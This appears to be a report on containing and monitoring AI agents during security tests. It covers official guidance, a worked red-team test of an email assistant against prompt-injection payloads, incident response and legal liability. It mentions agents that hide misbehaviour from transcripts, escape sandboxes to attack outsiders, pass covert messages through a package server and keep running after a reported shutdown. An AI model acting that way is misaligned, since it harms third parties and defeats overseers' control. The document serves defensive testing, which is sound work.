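Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that testers should treat an agent's transcript as untrusted input and protect the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure. Rein thinks current models are still fairly bad at hiding what they do, and notes that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. So transcripts remain very useful, but they shouldn't be the only record.

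Ordinary software bugs can damage logs too. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists fixes from October 2026 for bugs that could make Inspect's transcripts incomplete or inaccurate. Testers should install such updates and note which version produced each log.

The harness should write its records outside the sandbox, in an add-only store like the one for results. Each entry can also include a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that a later change to one entry no longer matches the next. This protects entries after the harness has written them, but it can't detect one that was wrong from the start. For that, the tester needs records from systems that the agent doesn't control:

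| Record | Who writes it | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Network log | A firewall outside the sandbox | A connection with no matching command in the transcript |
| Cloud log | The cloud provider | A login, new key or changed rule that the transcript doesn't explain |
| Model usage record | The model's provider | Calls that are missing from the harness's log |
| Mail log | The test mail server | A message that the transcript doesn't mention |

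Inspect makes the comparison with the model's provider easier. UK AISI says Inspect stores an ID for each request to most large providers, even if the tester has turned off logging of raw calls.

A mismatch doesn't prove that an agent tampered with anything, because a background program may have made the connection or two machines' clocks may disagree. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of the messages on the agents' board, and they warn that those times may be slightly wrong. Synchronizing the clocks on every machine in a test makes the records easier to compare.

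Before starting a batch, the tester can run one harmless command that contacts a permitted server, then check that it appears in the transcript and the network log. The tester can check the cloud and mail logs the same way, with a test login and a test email. If any record is missing an action it should contain, the tester should find out why before going ahead.

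## Australia's official guidance on securing AI test environments

Most of the precautions described so far came from organisations repairing their own mistakes. On 12 November 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gave similar advice in a government guide, *Securing AI testing environments*. The guide is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise tests and manage their risks, such as chief information security officers, but also for the technical teams that run them. Addressing leaders makes sense because an engineer's firewall doesn't help if a manager has approved an open connection. Some of the summer's worst failures came from decisions, such as AISI's judgement that open internet access was acceptable.

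The guide covers tests of a model's hacking ability and tests of agents that an organisation wants to use in cyber defence. It concentrates on the riskier tests, in which the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or the tester has weakened the model's safeguards. It excludes agents in everyday use, which ASD covers in a companion guide on adopting AI agents. ASD published the companion guide on 1 May with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026).

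A company that tests its own email assistant by attacking it is at the edge of the guidance's scope. The assistant has tools and credentials, but nobody is measuring its hacking ability or planning to use it in cyber defence. Most of the advice still applies to such a test.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) counts controls and workflows as part of the harness, so the term covers the firewall and the procedure for stopping a run. But in July, ASD had used "harness" to mean software that coordinates models and checks their work, and said that a good harness can matter as much to an agent's ability as the model. A contract between a lab and an evaluator should therefore define the term.

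### What ASD advises

ASD recommends starting with threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. For the email assistant, the testers would ask who each tool could affect. They should also ask what each permitted server can reach. A threat model that listed OpenAI's package server only as a source of packages would have missed the route the company's agents took.

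ASD also advises limiting permissions and using short-lived credentials that the tester can revoke quickly. Some services issue short-lived tokens that can't be revoked before they expire, so testers should check before the run whether they can revoke theirs.

The guide also covers monitoring and human oversight. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), in its 24 July advice on AI agents generally, recommended continuously monitoring agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use, and giving them more autonomy only as confidence grows. A tester can apply this by watching the first few runs closely before leaving a batch unattended. Nobody can watch hundreds of runs at once, so a large batch needs someone who receives the alarms, knows the scope and has the authority to stop the test.

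ASD says operators should practise emergency shutdowns and be able to isolate systems or end a test. A stop command may end the harness program but leave the agent's own processes running, so a drill should finish with a search for anything still active. OpenAI found another version of its research model running six days after staff had reported the shutdown complete.

The guide also covers incident planning, and ASD tells testers to fix vulnerabilities and apply lessons from incidents to later tests. ASD warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's replays support this warning, since even an explicit prohibition didn't always stop Mythos 5.

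### How the guide compares with other advice

AWS wrote its guidance for customers who attack their own agents, so it fits the email assistant better than ASD's does. It mainly aims to keep test attacks away from live systems, including an agent's memory. If testers attack a live assistant that keeps memory between sessions, a planted instruction could affect an employee days later, so AWS recommends testing a separate copy with its own memory. AWS also recommends defining the scope before testing and checking the logs afterwards to confirm that the test stayed within it. For systems with several agents, AWS suggests testing the links between them separately before testing the whole system.

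The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, is for the companies that build the most capable models. It followed the UK Prime Minister's commitment in September to work towards principles and standards for developing such models securely. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. OpenAI's experience supports this, because agents in its training runs were using the package server as a message board in May. Guidance that applies only to tests could have missed those runs.

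The United States published the most detailed advice on incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and a strict allowlist where possible, and tell testers to expect agents to find misconfigurations often.

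| Guidance | Intended readers | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD, November 2026 | Leaders and technical teams testing AI for cyber work | Containing agents during higher-risk tests | Guidance |
| AWS | Customers testing their own agents | Keeping attacks away from live systems | A company's advice to customers |
| AISI, October 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | Managing risks that arise during development | Proposals |
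| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents | Preventing and handling unauthorised actions by agents | Voluntary practices |

ASD, AWS and the US agencies agree on the main technical points, which are that testers should limit what the agent can reach, watch what it does, and enforce the limits outside the model. The US agencies also want agents to receive clear instructions about the scope. This is compatible with ASD's warning about prompts, because ASD warns only against relying on them alone.

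The advice is less specific about time limits and severity scores. ASD's key actions don't specify how long a short-lived credential should last or how quickly a shutdown should take effect. AWS advises testers to replace credentials after each assessment cycle, but a cycle could last a day or several months. The US agencies ask organisations to score the severity of incidents but leave the scoring system to future work.

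One of the US definitions could also mislead a red team. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and they count an action caused by a prompt injection as instructed. If the email assistant obeyed a payload and sent the inbox to a real stranger, that would not be a control incident, although it could still be an ordinary cyber security incident. A red team that copied the definition into its response plan would leave out one of the accidents it is most likely to have. The agencies' idea of a near miss is more useful, because an open firewall that no agent used would probably count as one.

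None of these documents creates a legal duty by itself. AISI says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, though it hopes the practices could inform formal standards later. A lab can make any of the advice binding by putting it in the evaluator's contract. A court might also consider published guidance, even if it is voluntary, when deciding whether a tester took reasonable care.

Six days after ASD published its guide, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's rules for AI safety. They include the lack of mandatory incident reporting and insufficient controls on containment before a model's release. The MPs also point out that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

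### Testing an email assistant from start to finish

*This test and its figures are invented.* A company with 80 employees has an AI assistant that reads, summarises and replies to mail. Two testers want to know whether a stranger's message can make it send confidential mail outside the company. One writes the attacks, and the other runs the environment and watches the alarms, so that the person most eager to finish the batch isn't the only one who decides whether to stop it.

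The testers write a one-page scope, and a manager responsible for the assistant signs it. The scope lists the version of the assistant, its tools, one test mailbox and four fictional employees. It excludes the live mail system and every real address, and gives the phone number of someone at the company who will answer during the test. The manager can give permission only for the company's own systems, so the testers also check that the model provider's terms allow this kind of attack.

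Next, the testers create a separate account with the model provider and cap its spending at $200. They also create a mailbox containing 200 invented messages. All the addresses end in .test, including the attacker's. The testers copy the layout of one newsletter from a real one to make it look authentic. Their copy of the assistant starts with an empty memory.

The assistant and its tools run in a disposable virtual machine. The virtual machine's only route out is through a gateway on another machine, which sends requests only to the model API. The gateway adds the testers' model key and rejects any other key. Some model providers offer web search and similar tools that run on their own servers, so a permitted call to the model could still make the provider open an outside web page, and the testers' firewall would detect only the call. The testers therefore set the gateway to reject any request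 that turns on such tools.

A local mail server accepts messages to any address and stores them without delivering them. The real assistant sends mail through its provider's online service, so the testers replace its mail tool with a fake that gives the same responses but passes messages to the local server. They remove the calendar tool, since a meeting invitation can also reach an outsider.

They then plant a canary credential, a fake cloud key that triggers an online alarm when used, in an old message from the fictional IT department. The assistant can't set off the alarm from a machine with no internet access, so the testers also search the stored mail and any refused requests for the key. The alarm is still useful if the key gets out some other way, such as through a log.

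Before the first attack, they run these checks from inside the virtual machine:

| Check | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Connect to the testers' own server on the internet, by name and by address | The connection fails, and the firewall logs the attempt |
| Repeat the attempt over IPv6 | The same |
| Look up an outside name in DNS | No address comes back |
| Use the mail tool to write to a tester's real address | The message appears only on the local server |
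| Call the model with a different key | The gateway refuses |
| Call the model with web search turned on | The gateway refuses |
| Make an ordinary call to the model | The call works |

The testers first confirm from another machine that their outside server is responding. If it were down, the forbidden connection would fail even with no firewall. Using a reserved documentation address would cause the same problem.

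They also write down that they will end the test if a connection bypasses the gateway, a message reaches a real inbox, the canary's alarm goes off, or the logs stop arriving for a minute. Either tester can stop it without asking the other. If the assistant forwards confidential mail to the attacker's .test address, the test continues, because that is the result they are looking for.

The stop command is meant to close the gateway and freeze the virtual machine, which preserves the evidence. In a practice run, the machine freezes but the gateway stays open, so the team corrects the script and tries again.

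The two testers run each of the 60 payloads five times, for 300 runs in total, and both watch the first ten. In run 47, the assistant opens the newsletter for the first time, and its mail tool tries to load a tracking image left in the copied layout. The firewall blocks the connection, which was to a real marketing company. No stop condition applies because the connection failed, but the testers pause the batch to find the cause. They replace the image's address with one ending in .test and repeat run 47. Without the firewall, every run that opened the newsletter would have contacted that company.

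When the batch is finished, the testers copy out the results and check that the logs are complete. They revoke the model key, confirm that the provider now refuses it, and close the test accounts. They then destroy both machines and any snapshots. The canary's alarm stays on as long as they keep the logs, since someone could find the key in them later. If anything remains unexplained, they still revoke the keys but keep the machines.

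### When a test reaches an outsider

The tester has to act first because the tester can stop the run. The tester should then use the network logs to find which outside systems the agent reached, and warn their owners. A useful warning includes the times, the addresses the traffic came from, what the agent did, which accounts or keys it used, and someone to call. It shouldn't include a working payload or copies of stolen data. The tester also shouldn't log in to an outside system to assess the damage.

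The lab that commissioned the test may be using the same model in other tests, so it needs to hear about an incident quickly. AISI briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 28 July, the day it discovered its incident, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. OpenAI says AISI told it on 3 August, six days later. AISI probably needed time to work out what each model had done, but a lab can start checking its own tests before it has those details. The contract could require a short first notice within a day and the details later. In August, OpenAI planned to review how it agrees with outside evaluators on scope, credential handling, stop conditions and incident notification.

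The provider of the service that the agent used or attacked, such as GitHub or PyPI, can take steps that neither the tester nor the lab can, such as cancelling tokens, removing malicious files and contacting account holders whom the tester can't identify. The tester should ask the provider to preserve a copy of the files and its access records before removing anything, because a quick cleanup could destroy the best independent record of what the agent did.

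Outsiders sometimes discover an attack first, so they need a way to reach the organisation responsible. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend setting up a channel for such reports in advance. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement before anyone had identified the attacker, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026).

Preserving evidence conflicts with the usual cleanup. The tester should suspend automatic deletion, freeze the machines, and record who copies each file. A hash of each file, made when it is copied, lets the tester show later that nobody has changed it. The tester's keys can be revoked before the copying is done, but the tester should first note which sessions are open.

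HSF Kramer advises organisations to expect several reporting deadlines to run at once. For example, UK data-protection law generally requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach of personal data it controls, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. An outside organisation that hasn't noticed the agent can't report anything until the tester contacts it. A tester that waits until its investigation is finished also delays that organisation's report and any warning to the people whose data the agent took.

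### Liability under computer-misuse law

Computer-misuse laws mostly concern people who knowingly enter systems without permission. Britain's main statute is the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. HSF Kramer explains that a person commits the section 1 offence by making a computer do something with the intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised.

These conditions are hard to apply to the test incidents. Irregular's staff didn't know that their tests were online. AISI's staff knew that theirs were, but they intended the agents to attack a simulated network, which AISI was entitled to do. Neither group seems to have intended to enter a stranger's system. The agents did pursue strangers' systems, but an AI agent isn't a legal person.

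Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes a possible gap in the law, since the Act may not cover someone who is careless in containing a dangerous system. Section 3 covers recklessness only about whether an act will impair a computer, and the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

A tester who learns that an agent has entered a stranger's computer and lets the run continue would find it much harder to deny knowing about the intrusion. It isn't clear that a court would treat this as an offence, but the possibility is another good reason to stop the run before investigating.

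In the United States, the equivalent law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It allows prosecutions and civil lawsuits, and Alston & Bird (2026) note that it requires proof of knowledge. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the CFAA when an autonomous agent causes the breach. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, no court had considered how to establish intent in such a case. On 5 August, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a CFAA claim over Perplexity's shopping agents, which had covertly entered customers' private Amazon accounts. Those agents were acting for the customers, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that attacks an unrelated third party during a test.

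Other kinds of law could matter sooner. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of contract may be the most immediate legal problem when an agent breaks a platform's rules, and says GitHub reportedly confirmed such a violation in AISI's case. A victim without a contract might sue for negligence, which doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm. The dispute would then be about which organisation was careless. In *AI liability enters the real world*, Penningtons Manches Cooper expects most arguments to be about where liability falls among developers, model providers, integrators and cloud companies.

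Testers can settle part of this in advance with a contract that states who configures the network, who confirms that it is isolated, who warns outsiders and who pays for any damage. The contract can't stop an outsider from suing any of the parties, but it would have helped in Anthropic's case, where a misunderstanding left the tests connected to the internet.

Making careless containment a crime would give victims more protection, but it could deter small independent evaluators, who can least afford lawyers. A duty to report incidents and compensate victims seems a better first step. The UK committee identifies gaps in both areas.

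### Can small evaluators afford these controls?

Strict controls could make independent testing harder. AISI needed two months and help from the National Cyber Security Centre to rebuild its controls, and a small nonprofit or university group might not survive a pause that long. Labs could also cite demanding security rules as a reason to refuse critics access. If only a few large evaluators remained, a shared failure like Irregular's could affect more labs.

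The usual reply is to match the controls to the risk. ASD already limits its guide to higher-risk testing. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, offers an "Access–Risk Matrix" for judging the risks of different kinds of model access. RUSI developed the matrix with advice from 39 experts, including evaluators and people from AI labs.

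The email test uses invented data and a fake mail server, and needs no internet access except to reach the model, so two people could probably prepare it in a few days with free software. But an evaluator testing a strong hacking agent with its safeguards off needs a microVM, separate network controls, live monitoring and someone on call whenever the agent runs. An evaluator that can't provide these should choose a safer test, because a small budget doesn't reduce the risk to strangers.

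Sharing infrastructure can reduce the cost further. AISI has published a Playbook based on two years of building its own testing software, with links to the open-source parts. A single researcher can use one component, and a larger group can copy the overall design. Irregular's promised white paper could also help.

As an invented example, suppose a secure environment takes 15 days to build and each test then takes one day to set up. An evaluator that runs three tests a year would spend 6 days per test in the first year. Ten such evaluators sharing one environment would spend 1.5 days per test. Sharing saves this time only if the environment suits all their tests, and someone still has to maintain it.

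Shared systems can also spread mistakes. If ten evaluators use the same faulty firewall rule, all ten may be connected to the internet without knowing it. Sharing code and designs is therefore safer than sharing one running environment, but before every batch, each evaluator should still try a connection that its own setup is meant to block.

The labs could pay for some of this, since they benefit from the tests and decide whether to supply models without safeguards. They could also host the tests, but then a lab could watch the evaluator's methods and would control much of the evidence. A grant for the evaluator to run its own environment would better protect the evaluator's independence, provided the money doesn't depend on the results.
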